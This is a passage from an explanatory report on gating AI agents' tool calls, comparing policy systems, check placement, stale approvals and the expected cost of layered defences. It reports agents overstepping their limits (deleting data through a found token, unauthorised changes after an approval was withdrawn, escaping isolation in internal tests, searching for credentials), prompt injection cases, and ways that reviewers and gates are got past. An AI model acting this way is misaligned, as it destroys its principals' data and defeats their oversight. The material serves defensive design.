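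Tiffany and colleagues tested two of Google's models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.8 Flash) and two of Anthropic's (Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5). In each test, the same model wrote the policy and did the work. The tasks came from AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a set of 108 longer tasks with more than 600 tools. To measure security, they assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and looked for any sequence of permitted calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a much stricter test than counting how often a model follows injected instructions. They compared the policies with a list of permitted tools, which a model also wrote for each task.

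| Measure | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash: attacks ruled out | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models: attacks ruled out | 0% | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

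The Toolathlon results are the better guide for an agent that has a legitimate use for a dangerous tool. Many AgentDojo attacks need a tool that the task doesn't use, so even a simple list of allowed tools stops them. Tiffany and colleagues built the Toolathlon attacks from the task's own tools. Sapien stopped twice as many of these attacks as the list did, but about a third were still possible.

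Models completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien. On AgentDojo, each model finished 1 to 5 fewer of the 97 tasks than without a policy. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, the four models together succeeded in 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 of 80 without it.

Writing the policy took 43 to 100 seconds on AgentDojo, depending on the model, while the average task without a policy took 12 to 62 seconds. Writing the policy for a simple refund could easily take longer than the refund itself. Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing templates for similar tasks, which would suit a shop that issues hundreds of refunds a day.

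### When the generated policy is wrong

A policy can be too strict because the generator has never seen the shop's data. In one AgentDojo task, the predicate checked for "London Luxury Hotel", the name the user had written, but the database listed it as "London Luxury". In another, a model rejected a change to a rent "standing order" because the system stored it as a single payment. The same could happen with the refund if the order record stored the price in cents and the predicate was written for dollars.

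Showing the agent the denial helps if there is another way to do the job. On Toolathlon, Sapien denied 233 calls, and the agent resolved 84% of these denials within one retry. On AgentDojo, denials were rarer but did more harm. Sapien denied 54 calls across the four models. An allowed call followed in only 17 cases, and 11 of the 20 affected tasks failed. Most of these denials blocked the call that made the actual change, such as updating a payment. No other tool could make that change, so the agent repeated itself or gave up. If Sapien wrongly denied the $84 refund, asking the support worker would be better than sending the agent the faulty predicate again. Tiffany and colleagues chose not to involve the user, to avoid burdening people with enforcement. That is sensible when denials are frequent and the agent can usually recover, but less so when a denial ends the task.

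A policy can also be too loose. By the published percentages, 223 of the 3,796 attack cases on AgentDojo got past Sapien, but only about 4 of them did so because the generator wrote a looser policy than it could have. On the full Toolathlon set, loose policies accounted for about 12 of the 75 successful attacks, often because the policy named a folder instead of one file. Most of the remaining attacks worked through the content of a permitted action, like the false pressure report in Aljumaily and colleagues' experiment. A better policy-writing model would therefore stop only a small share of these attacks.

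These results come from requests in which the user clearly states what they want. If an inbox contains two people called Bob, a request to "reply to Bob" produces a policy that allows a reply to either. If the support worker types 1128 by mistake, Sapien will enforce a refund of the wrong order.

The tests also provide little evidence about coding agents. Tiffany and colleagues removed a tool that runs arbitrary Python and required policies to restrict which shell commands the agent could use. A predicate can easily check the amount of a refund but can't generally determine what a page of code will do. Coding agents work mostly through code and shell commands, so Sapien would also need narrower tools or a sandbox.

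### Cedar: rules from the operator

AgentCore is Amazon's service for running agents. Its policy feature became generally available on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). The agent's tool calls go through a gateway, which checks each one against rules that the operator keeps outside the agent's code. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer, adds in *Agent Safety is a Box* that the agent can't bypass the gateway because the environment it runs in blocks network traffic to anywhere else.

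This rule for the shop follows the pattern of AWS's own refund example, with a shortened name for the gateway:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop___refund_order",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when {
  context.input.amount < 500 &&
  principal.hasTag("username") &&
  principal.getTag("username") == "refund-agent"
};
```

`permit` is the effect, and the alternative is `forbid`. The next three lines set the scope. The principal is whoever makes the call, here an account that has logged in through OAuth, a common login standard. The action is one tool, and the resource is the gateway through which the call arrives. The `when` part adds three conditions. The first uses the amount given in the call, and the other two check that the account has a username and that the username is `refund-agent`.

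The gateway denies everything that no rule permits, and a matching `forbid` overrides any `permit`. An operator could therefore write one rule forbidding the deletion of orders, and a `permit` added later by mistake couldn't override it. Sending the email needs its own `permit`. Without it, the agent could refund the customer but not write to them.

The rule allows the $84 refund and would block one of $840. It would also allow the attacker's $400 refund, or a $499 refund on any other order, as many times as the agent requested it. Brooker argues for this kind of gate with a stricter example, in which no refund may exceed the purchase price and each order gets at most one. Brooker is right that such a policy would limit losses whatever the model does. But the sample rule in the same post contains only the $500 ceiling, and Cedar alone couldn't count earlier refunds because it evaluates each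 call without a record of earlier ones.

### Rules with a memory

AWS has since added a language called Dogwood, which extends Cedar with conditions on earlier calls. AWS's *Temporal policies* gives the example of a share sale that goes through only if someone approved the same sale within the previous hour. A similar rule for the shop could require the agent to have looked up order 1182 in the same session before refunding it. The rule could also check the refund against the lookup's result, requiring the amount to equal the order's price and the email to go to the address on record. Such a rule is close to Sapien's policy, except that the operator writes it once for all orders.

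The memory covers at most 24 hours and only one session, and the caller supplies the session's ID. A new session starts every count from zero, so a rule of one refund per order wouldn't stop someone from getting another refund in a new session. The payment system itself still has to reject the second refund.

Simultaneous calls can also get past a limit on a running total. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) describes AWS's example of three $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. If the rule counts completed transfers and all three requests arrive before any transfer finishes, the total is still zero and all three pass. A rule that counts requests denies the third. The two rules differ by one word, and testing one transfer at a time would not reveal the difference. Operators who use these conditions also lose Cedar's tools for proving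 properties of a set of rules.

Many operators will write their rules in English and let AWS convert them. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* lists typical mistakes, such as "Allow processing refunds under $500", which doesn't say who may do it, and the vague "when the amount is reasonable". Operators still need to read the converted rules. They can also run new rules in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them. Logging a week of ordinary refunds this way would show which legitimate calls a rule would have blocked. CaMeL and Sapien can't be tested in quite the same way, since each request gets a new program or policy.

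### How a gate knows that a call is destructive

All three systems depend on someone knowing what each tool does. A gate can't determine from the name `close_order` whether anyone can reopen the order. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets a tool's supplier label it as read-only, destructive or safe to repeat. These labels are advisory under the specification, so a gate that lets every "read-only" call through relies on the supplier having labeled the tool correctly. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) cites a census of 98,291 tools in which the labels were common but too coarse to show what a call does.

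Kovalenko and Redchych built a test world with better tool labels. The labels show whether each tool only computes, reads, writes or destroys, whether repeating a call changes anything further, and which records it touches. A call is "destructive" if nobody can undo its effect, even if it deletes nothing. Both steps of "refund order 1182 and email the customer" are therefore destructive, because the first pays out money and the customer may have read the email. A program can then check a log for destructive calls that the user hadn't confirmed, without relying on a model's judgment.

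The researchers used this to train a small open model, Qwen3-4B, as an office assistant. Before training, the model made 94 unconfirmed destructive calls in 498 tasks; afterward, it made almost none. They then gave it 547 tasks in an online shop with tools it had never seen. The untrained model made 7 unconfirmed destructive calls there, and the trained one made 24. The model had apparently learned to ask before using particular tools rather than before destructive calls in general.

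Adding the labels to the tools' descriptions and varying the tools' names in training reduced the 24 to 19, but the change was not statistically significant. Another version, trained to decline requests that its tools couldn't serve, made 64, mostly refunds and purchases made without asking. A larger model may well use labels better.

A gate, though, can use the labels immediately by holding every call labelled destructive until the user confirms. This works for new tools as well as familiar ones, although no label can describe a tool that runs any command it receives. The labels have to be right, so an operator should check them for any tool that can move money or delete data, and treat unlabelled tools as destructive.

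### When the task doesn't fit the rules

The main objection to all of these systems is that somebody has to anticipate the task. Whatever the rules leave out becomes either a false block or permission to do too much. The refund shows how differently the three handle this:

| Situation | CaMeL | Sapien | The Cedar rule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's message asks for $400 | No effect, since the program takes the amount from the order | Denied, since the amount doesn't match the order | Allowed |
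| The customer's address appears only in a message | A policy blocks the email or asks the user | Depends on whether the generator allowed for it | Depends on a separate rule for email |
| The shop requires a return label before a refund | The program fails unless it includes that step | Denied unless the policy includes that step | Allowed if any rule permits that tool |
| The support worker types the wrong order number | Refunds the wrong order | Refunds the wrong order | Refunds the wrong order, if under $500 |

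The reruns show that the objection is strongest against CaMeL with strict policies. Asking the user to approve each doubtful value would recover some of the lost tasks, but people who are frequently asked for approval soon approve nearly everything.

Cedar tends to fail in the other direction, by allowing too much. An operator can't foresee order 1182, so the rule has to be loose enough for every order. Cedar's false blocks are easier to fix, however, because they tend to repeat. If the ceiling is too low, staff will keep hitting it, and somebody can raise it once for everyone. This suits an agent with one narrow job. A general assistant would need rules so broad that they allowed most of what an attacker wants.

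Sapien is the best approach for general agents, and its results are good evidence that a policy can be fairly tight without blocking much work. But those results depend on which model writes the policy. When Narisetty and colleagues used a 7B model to write Progent's rules, their agent failed a large share of the tasks it could otherwise complete. Tiffany and colleagues used far stronger models, and their agent failed only a few more tasks than it did without a policy.

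An operator can also require a call to pass both a fixed rule and the task's policy. The task's policy would limit the refund to $84 on order 1182. If the generator made a mistake in that policy, the Cedar rule would still limit the loss to less than $500 per call. For a database agent, the fixed rule could forbid any deletion in production, while the task's policy named the test tables that the agent may empty. Fixed rules are best for the few actions that should be forbidden in every task, because an operator can list those without anticipating specific requests.

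Neither kind of rule applies to a call that bypasses the gate. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request directly to Railway with a token it had found, so a policy on its official tools would not have covered the request. Brooker's network restriction would have blocked it if the gateway had been the only way to reach Railway.

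## Where the check sits: experiments on tool calls

Where a check sits matters even when every call passes through it. The same rule can work in one part of the harness and fail in another, and an approval that was valid when the harness checked it may no longer be valid when the change takes effect.

### One identity rule, enforced in two places

In *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows*, Lim, Sharudin and colleagues (2026) tested agents on customer service at a simulated bank. In each of 97 tasks, a second model plays a customer with a request, such as disputing a charge or closing an account. The agent has to work out the procedure from the bank's documents and then change the customer's records. A typical task needs eight changes, and the agent gets credit only if the final database matches the expected one. The agent is also supposed to log a successful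 identity check before changing anything.

The comparison covers three designs, all run on DeepSeek-v4-Pro with the necessary documents already in the prompt. The unguarded agent has only its instructions and can call any tool at any time. In the phased design, ordinary code moves the conversation through greeting, triage, verification, planning, execution and confirmation, and offers the model only the tools for the current phase. If the agent enters the execution phase without having verified the customer, the code sends it back. The third design is the unguarded agent plus one rule on its tools. If the agent tries to change a record before logging a successful identity check, the harness blocks the call and tells the agent to verify the customer.

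| Design | Tasks with a write before verification | Task success | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 4.3% (4 of 93) | 0.462 | $0.0091 |
| Phases | 4.4% (4 of 90) | 0.200 | $0.0155 |
| Check on each write | 0% (0 of 96) | 0.490 | $0.0224 |

Lim and colleagues also report the last result as 0 of 467 writes. The 467 are all the write calls in those runs, not 467 attempts to break the rule. In the unguarded runs, 1.4% of write calls came too early, which would be six or seven in 467, so the check probably prevented only a handful. The zero was also guaranteed, because the code cannot run a write before verification. The more informative result is that the agent still completed its tasks about as often as before (the difference between 0.490 and 0.462 is within the noise), although each task cost about two and a half times as much.

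The phased design failed because its check controls which phase comes next, not whether a write runs. The code infers the phase from a few stored facts, such as whether the agent has identified the customer. If it infers the wrong phase, the model can make a write that is never checked against the identity rule. The phases also interfered with ordinary work, because the model had only some of its tools at any moment and had to reply in the form that each phase expected. The model got the details right in 53% of its writes, compared with 72% without a guard.

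DeepSeek-v4-Pro was an easy case because it rarely broke the rule. Without a guard, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote too early in 41.7% of tasks. The phases cut this to 11.7%, but task success fell from 0.250 to 0.053. Written procedures in the prompt cut early writes to 15.6% and lowered task success to 0.156. Lim and colleagues tested the check on each write only with DeepSeek-v4-Pro, so it is unclear how well a model that often breaks the rule would recover after a block.

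### When a check raises task success

Blocking a bad write can also help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) uses the airline tasks from τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark. The airline's tools carry out any correctly formatted call, even one that the airline's policy forbids. If the agent cancels an ineligible booking, the tool reports success and the database is now wrong. Of GPT-4o mini's failures, 78% were silent, meaning that the final database was wrong but no tool had returned an error.

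Reddy and colleagues added four short programs that read the database before each write. One blocks a cancellation if the fare, the timing, the insurance or a flight already taken rules it out. The others block changes to the number of passengers, incorrect baggage updates, and writes to records the agent has not read. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and can try something else.

| Model | Runs per condition | Success without checks | Success with checks |
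|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-5.2 gain is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.4 to 20.8 points. Both models are old by late 2026. A current model would probably break fewer rules and so gain less.

For GPT-4o mini, most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks where a check fired. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, solving 26% of tasks in all five runs, up from 8%.

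The cancellation check did best when a customer gave a false time to qualify for a cancellation. With the checks, the agents solved this task in 16 of 16 runs, compared with at most 1 of 16 without them. A model has no reason to refuse if it believes the customer, but the check uses the booking record. Over the whole experiment, the cancellation check blocked 161 calls, all correctly.

The baggage check was nearly useless, because 40 of the 42 calls it blocked were part of the correct solution. Reddy and colleagues removed one check at a time from a set of five. Removing the cancellation check lowered success by 2 points, while removing any of the others raised it by 3 to 6 points. Anyone installing such checks should therefore test each one separately, because a set of checks can work well overall even if one of them lowers success.

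A correct block doesn't always lead the agent to complete the task either. In one task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. The checks also help little where the tools already enforce the policy. In the benchmark's online shop, a forbidden call returns an error and changes nothing. Adding checks there lowered the success rate from 62.5% to 57.8%. The drop could be chance, although a bug in the checks did block some corrected retries.

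If a check crashes, the harness runs the call anyway. This avoids false blocks, but a bug in the check could let a deletion through, so an operator shouldn't copy this choice for destructive actions.

### When the facts change after the check

In these two benchmarks, the check and the write happen together. On a live system, an approval may come minutes or hours before the action. *Mind the Gap: Time-of-Check to Time-of-Use Vulnerabilities in LLM-Enabled Agents* (2025) found room for a harmful change between two steps in 56 of 66 benchmark tasks. Even in the very short time between a browser agent looking at a button and clicking it, the web page may change so that the same click does something else, as *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) describes.

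Suppose that at 10:00 an agent asks to empty the orders table in the database called "test", and the owner approves. In Shu's design, the system then issues a single-use permission:

permission = MACₖ(action ‖ conditions ‖ *n*)

The action is the exact command and its target, which at 10:00 is server 7. The conditions include who asked, on whose authority, and under which version of the policy. The number *n* can be used only once. MACₖ is a message authentication code, a kind of checksum that nobody can produce without the secret key *k*, so the agent can't forge or alter a permission.

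At 10:02, an administrator points the name "test" at server 2, which holds customers' data. When the agent's command arrives at 10:03, a system that checked only at 10:00 would run it and delete the customers' orders. The check at the moment of commitment reevaluates the target and conditions, finds server 2 instead of server 7, and rejects the command. It would also reject the command if the owner had withdrawn the approval at 10:02. If nothing had changed, the database would, in a single indivisible step, empty the table and mark *n* as used, so sending the command again would fail.

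This works only if the permission records the right facts. If it recorded only the name "test", it would still match at 10:03 and the database would empty the wrong table.

For the safety test, Shu took 10,302 tool calls that an agent had proposed in AgentDojo and used a program to change the circumstances after approval. The changes made 4,403 of the calls invalid.

| What the system checks | Invalid calls let through |
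|---|---|
| Everything, but only at approval | 100% |
| At commitment, the action only | 60.5% |
| At commitment, the conditions only | 39.0% |
| At commitment, both | 0% |

The 100% was inevitable, since every change came after the approval. The middle rows are more useful because they show that a permission tied only to the exact command still misses most of the changes.

All four versions let through all 5,899 calls that were still valid. In 2,847 full runs under attack, the agent completed 80.6% of its tasks with or without the check at commitment. Prompt injections succeeded in 1.6% of runs either way. The check confirms only that an approval still holds, so it can't help if the system approved the attacker's action. A stricter set of rules cut successful attacks to 0.1% but reduced completed tasks to 69.4%.

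Shu's design did worse on the test suite in *CONTINUITY* (Zheng and Yang, 2026), which has 3,460 scripted scenarios, 2,560 of them attacks. Shu's check allowed all 700 harmless tasks, but it also let through an invalid action in 25% of the attacks. Most of the attacks that got through depended on facts that the check's permissions leave out, such as where a value came from. In one example, a gateway approves a payment to "merchant 9", and another component translates that name into an attacker's bank account. If the system issues the permission only after the translation, the permission will match the attacker's account. Zheng and Yang's own design stopped every attack, but they had built the suite to exercise that design's rules, and they warn that the suite doesn't estimate real-world attack rates.

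### Frontier models and withdrawn approvals

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested a similar check with more capable models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 each fixed software bugs and then published the code. In some runs, after the agent had read the approval for production, the owner withdrew it without telling the agent. When the release service didn't check the approval at publication, the agents published to production in all 12 of these runs. The code passed its tests, so a benchmark that scored only the finished work would have counted these runs as successes.

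With the check, the agent never published to production in the 12 runs where approval had been withdrawn. In 11 of them, it published instead to a staging system, which had its own approval and was named as the fallback in the release instructions. In the other run, it stopped. In all 12 runs with a valid approval, it published normally. The clear fallback probably helped, since an agent without one can only stop or ask.

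The models usually respected a withdrawal of approval once they knew about it. In another of Santos-Grueiro's tests, Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 of 36 runs when it received no notice, but in only 1 of 36 when it did. Sonnet's count fell from 30 to 0. Giving the models a tool for checking the approval worked well for Sol, which used it in 34 runs and made 2 unauthorised changes, but Sonnet used it in only 12 runs and made 22 unauthorised changes.

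In some software, though, the model has no chance to refuse. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause a tool call until a person approves it, then run it without giving the model another turn. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts during this pause. LangChain alone ran all 28 affected writes, whereas adding the check blocked them all. Better training could not have prevented those writes, because the model had made the calls before the facts changed.

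Similar faults have turned up in real products. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories for faults, since fixed, in the agent products Cursor, Claude Code and OpenClaw. In five, an approval still applied after a change that should have cancelled it. For example, if an OpenClaw user approved a command that ran a script, the approval remained valid even after someone rewrote the script. In the other 12, the approval had never covered what the agent ran.

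Checking again just before the write is still not enough if the check and the write are separate steps. When Santos-Grueiro withdrew an approval between them, the write went through in every run. Making the check part of the write avoids this, but then one agent's write can invalidate the approvals of other agents working on the same record. Of 16 simultaneous writes to one record, only one succeeded, because it changed the record and made the other 15 approvals out of date. Those agents would need new approvals.

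### Harness, operating system or database

Both checks that Lim and Reddy and their colleagues tested are in the harness. That was sufficient because the simulated agents had no other route to the database, but a coding agent with a command line has many other routes.

NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* gives another reason not to rely on the harness. Some harnesses let developers replace core behaviours with plugins, and a layer designed to be modified can't reliably protect its own controls from modification. NVIDIA proposes running the harness inside a separate runtime that holds the credentials and enforces the policy. NVIDIA develops such a runtime, OpenShell, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the argument is sound for any harness whose files or settings the agent can edit. It is weaker for a harness on a separate machine that the agent can't alter, although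 that harness could still miss a call that bypasses it.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how many rule violations a harness misses. They took 38 rules from real coding projects, such as running the tests before committing code, and wrote 114 sequences of actions that broke them. Some broke a rule directly, and others did so inside a script or a file that looked harmless. Three kinds of check on tool calls detected only 34% to 40% of the violations and almost none of the hidden ones. ActPlane enforces rules in the core of the operating system, where it can detect a forbidden command even if a script started it. It detected 77% of the violations.

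However, a check further from the model has less information about the task. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) notes that a hook inside the harness has the parsed call, the agent's identity and the state of the work. A proxy on the network has to reconstruct the meaning of each message and may be unable to identify which of several agents sent it. Zheng and colleagues examined the instruction files of 64 projects and found that 74% of the rules with effects visible to the system needed more context before software could enforce them. For example, "Run the full test suite" has to become a particular command. ActPlane gets this context by having an agent write the concrete rules, which are sometimes too broad. ActPlane wrongly interfered with 18 of 76 sequences that obeyed the rules.

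A bare error message from the operating system also gives the agent no explanation. When ActPlane returned only a generic denial, the agent then complied after 31% of detected violations. When it returned the reason and a way to comply, this rose to 98%. The gain in Reddy and colleagues' experiment may partly come from the same effect, since their checks also returned reasons.

| Where the check runs | What it knows | What it can miss |
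|---|---|---|
| Harness | The user's request, the agent's identity, the proposed call | Actions inside scripts; calls by another route; edits to the harness |
| Operating system | Files, programs and connections, including those a script opens | The user's purpose; changes inside a remote service |
| Database or other resource | The current records and permissions | The user's purpose, unless the call carries proof of it |

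The operating system on the agent's machine can't protect everything either. In a separate set of 361 office tasks, ActPlane prevented 78 of 106 unsafe outcomes. Those it missed included changes to databases inside other services, which its checks could not observe. For a database that several agents and programs can reach, the best place for the rule is the database itself, because every deletion passes through it. This is why Railway's 48-hour delay became much more useful once it applied to the API as well as the dashboard.

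Permissions like Shu's can recover some of the lost context. The harness has the user's approval, and the permission carries it to the database, which can compare it with the exact deletion. The database still has no information about why the user wanted the table emptied, but it no longer has to accept every command sent with a valid credential.

Lower layers can fail too. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, describes how agents in OpenAI's internal tests escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Moving a check out of the harness gives the agent fewer ways around it, but someone still has to find and close the ones that remain.

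### From scripted tasks to open-ended work

The guarantees in these experiments generalize better than the percentages. If every write to a database has to pass an identity check, an agent can't write before verification, whether the customer is scripted or real. How often this prevents harm and whether the agent then finishes its work depend on the tasks.

Small changes to a benchmark can greatly alter how much the checks appear to help. On eight airline tasks that Reddy and colleagues chose for their many rule violations, the checks raised success by 30 points instead of 12. The researchers looked for a second benchmark that could show the same benefit and found none. In WorkBench, a set of simulated office tasks, users rarely gave the agent any reason to break a rule.

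The results also depend on the simulated customer. Lim and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-Flash wrote before verification in 32.0% of tasks when one model played the customer and in 10.4% when a stronger model did. A bank's results would likewise depend on whether its customers volunteer their details at once or argue. The bank could measure its own rate by logging how often its agent attempts a write before verification.

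Open-ended work also has fewer rules that a program can check. An airline's database records whether a fare allows cancellation, but no database records whether a file in a researcher's folder is still needed. Of the 1,361 rules that Zheng and colleagues found in projects' instruction files, ActPlane could enforce only the 45% that covered commands, file access or connections. Checking another 38% required inspecting what the agent had written, which other software can sometimes do. The remaining 17% covered things like how the agent reasons or explains itself, and developers have to rely mainly on the model to follow those.

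## Calculating what each layer adds

A company that can afford one improvement to its coding agent might buy a better model, build a stricter gate or keep better backups. A simple formula lets it compare all three:

expected loss = *n* × *p* × *q* × *D*.

Here *n* is the number of tasks in a year, *p* is the chance that the model attempts a destructive step during a task, *q* is the chance that the gate lets that attempt through, and *D* is the average damage from an attempt that gets through. Training and prompt rules lower *p*, and gates lower *q*. Backups lower *D*, and so does narrowing the agent's reach, which limits what it can destroy.

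Gates also stop legitimate work. If a gate wrongly blocks a share *f* of tasks and each false block costs *c*, then

total cost = *n* × (*p* × *q* × *D* + *f* × *c*).

### A coding agent with full or read-only access

The values in this example are invented. A company gives its agent 10,000 tasks a year, and the model attempts a destructive write to the production database in one of every 1,000 tasks, or ten times a year. Each successful attempt costs the company $100,000.

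With full access, the only safeguard is a reviewer model that lets 20% of these attempts through. It also wrongly blocks 1% of tasks, but each wrong block costs only $5 because the agent usually finds another way. With read-only access, the database server rejects the agent's writes, though *q* is still 0.1% because the agent might find another credential or somebody might have set the permissions wrongly. But 4% of tasks need to change production data, and an engineer has to make each of those changes by hand, which costs $40 each time.

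The last row keeps full access and adds a restore feature that cuts the damage to $5,000.

| Access | Attempts a year | Let through | Damage each | Expected loss | False blocks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, with reviewer | 10 | 20% | $100,000 | $200,000 | $500 | $200,500 |
| Read-only | 10 | 0.1% | $100,000 | $1,000 | $16,000 | $17,000 |
| Full, with reviewer and restore | 10 | 20% | $5,000 | $10,000 | $500 | $10,500 |

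Read-only access costs far more in lost work than the reviewer does, but its total cost is much lower. A better model could reverse that. The first two totals are equal when *p* is about 0.0078%, or one destructive attempt in roughly 13,000 tasks. As with clean test runs, a company would need about three times that many tasks without an attempt, or 39,000, to be confident its model is this good. At 10,000 tasks a year, that would take almost four years, and the company would probably have changed models several times by then.

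Assuming the backup always survives, restore costs even less, because it blocks almost nothing. If one successful deletion in ten also destroyed the backup, the average damage would rise to $14,500 and the total to $29,500, well above the cost of read-only access. Restore remains the cheapest option only if fewer than about 3.4% of deletions also destroy the backup. At both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, a single request deleted the data and the owner's backups, so a company should check whether this could happen to its own backups before relying on restore.

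The table covers only destructive writes. An agent with read-only access can still copy customer records to the wrong place, and restoring a backup doesn't undo the leak. Leaks require separate values of *p*, *q* and *D*.

### Halving *p* and halving *q*

Halving either *p* to 0.05% or *q* to 10% would cut the expected loss with full access from $200,000 to $100,000. The two improvements differ in how long they last and how easily the company can check them.

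The value of *p* changes with every new model. When OpenAI replayed its staff's coding tasks, it flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 0.063% of GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper relative of Astra, was flagged in 0.083% of runs on a slightly smaller set of tasks. Used as *p* in the example, these rates give expected losses of $270,000, $126,000 and $166,000 respectively. The flags cover much more than database writes, so the rates only show how much *p* can vary between models. A lower total can also hide an increase in one behaviour. Astra was flagged more often than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials, which matters a lot to an operator who keeps a production password in a file.

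The same model can also behave differently in longer sessions. OpenAI tested this on dots, its always-on agents built on Astra, by giving them chains of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without the user saying so. With five tasks between the first and the last, dots committed moderate violations in 8.6% of runs. With ten, this rose to 19.7%. None of the violations was severe, but a company that measured *p* on short tasks would underestimate it for an agent that works all day.

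Attackers can change *p* the most. In an automated test, dots received 16,600 malicious emails across 100 runs, and none of the attacks succeeded. But human testers found weaknesses in how dots disclosed sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI tightened the instructions on when to ask, which fixed the problems in the scenarios it retested. It launched dots with some known vulnerabilities because it judged them hard to exploit.

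Suppose a new attack raises *p* in the example to 1%, regardless of how the model was trained. The expected loss with full access becomes $2 million, even for a company that had spent its money on halving *p*. If the company had halved *q* instead, its expected loss would be $1 million. With read-only access, it would be $10,000.

An operator can often check *q* directly, for example by logging in with the read-only credential and trying to delete a dummy table. A new model doesn't change the result, but the operator still has to repeat the test because a rule can go out of date. An O'Reilly essay on agent security describes an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, disclosed in September 2025, in which hidden instructions in a web form led an agent to send customer data to a domain on Salesforce's list of trusted destinations. The rule still worked as written, but the domain's registration had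 expired and researchers had bought it for about five dollars.

Reviewer models are much harder to inspect, and an agent can try again after a block. If each attempt has an independent 20% chance of getting past the reviewer, an agent has a 49% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Retrying doesn't help against a server that rejects all writes. Even so, no gate's *q* is exactly zero, since OpenAI reported in 2026 that models had got past isolation during internal tests.

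Lowering *p* has its own advantages, since it also helps with actions for which nobody has built a gate and leads to fewer interruptions.

Very different risks can also have the same expected loss. Two hundred losses of $1,000 a year and a 2% annual chance of losing $10 million both average $200,000 a year, but only the second might close the company. If the company can't survive the larger loss, it should limit *D* before trying to reduce the average. Narrower credentials and backups outside the agent's reach both limit *D*, whereas better training only makes the $10 million loss less likely.

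### Why the layers can't be multiplied as if independent

The formula multiplies *p* by *q*, which is correct only if *q* was measured on this model's attempts. A reviewer's score may be quite different on another model's mistakes.

In OpenAI's computer-use test, for example, adding auto-review cut GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate from 22.0% to 4.3%, leaving about 20% of its failures. It cut Astra's rate only from 2.4% to 1.8%, leaving 75%. Applying Sol's 20% to Astra would predict a failure rate of 0.5%, but the measured rate was nearly four times that. An operator who already used auto-review and switched from Sol to Astra might expect a ninefold improvement, because the rate without auto-review fell from 22.0% to 2.4%, but the rate with auto-review fell only 2.4-fold.

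This doesn't necessarily mean that the reviewer got worse. Suppose it always stops obvious failures and always misses subtle ones. In 1,000 runs, Sol would have made 177 obvious failures and 43 subtle ones, and Astra 6 obvious and 18 subtle. Those numbers reproduce all four published rates with an unchanged reviewer. Training would have removed 97% of the obvious failures but only 58% of the subtle ones, leaving few that the reviewer could catch. The real division is surely less neat, and the published rates can't show whether this explanation is right.

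OpenAI also gives no sample size for the test. If there were 500 runs in each condition, Astra would have failed 12 times without the reviewer and 9 times with it. That difference could easily be chance, so the reviewer might not have helped Astra. It is much less likely to have stopped 80% of Astra's failures, as it seems to have done for Sol, because that would leave two or three failures instead of nine. With far fewer runs, the evidence against an 80% reduction would also be weak.

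The announcement also doesn't specify whether the runs with and without auto-review used the same research configuration, so the reviewer may not have been the only difference between them. The shares of failures that remained, 20% and 75%, are therefore only rough estimates of *q*.

The confirmation policy in OpenAI's simulated workplaces shows the same pattern, though. With the policy in place, 37% to 43% of the bad outcomes remained for the three GPT-5.6 models, and 88% remained for Astra. Two tests from one company don't establish a general rule, but they are reason enough to measure a reviewer again after changing the agent's model.

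How much a second gate adds depends on how often it misses the same commands as the first. Suppose a reviewer and a tired human approver each miss 10% of destructive commands. If their mistakes are independent, 1% of the commands get past both. If they miss exactly the same commands, 10% get past both and the second gate adds nothing. If they never miss the same command, none get past both. Without data on how the mistakes overlap, the only safe estimate of the combined miss rate is the lower of the two individual rates, which here is 10%.

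Gates that fail for different reasons are more likely to be close to independent. A reviewer may misread the user's request, and an administrator may give a database credential too much access, but these errors have little reason to happen together. A reviewer and a narrow credential therefore make a better pair than two reviewers, because a hostile model could defeat both reviewers with one well-worded request. Trębacz and colleagues warn that auto-review doesn't protect against a model that hides its intentions, because the model can make a request that looks harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

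O'Reilly's essay goes further and rejects model-based reviewers as gates, since a second model can be fooled in the same way as the first. That is too strict, because cutting Sol's failures by roughly 80% is still worthwhile, especially where no fixed rule would work. But the essay is right that a company shouldn't count a reviewer as a hard limit.

### Sorting actions

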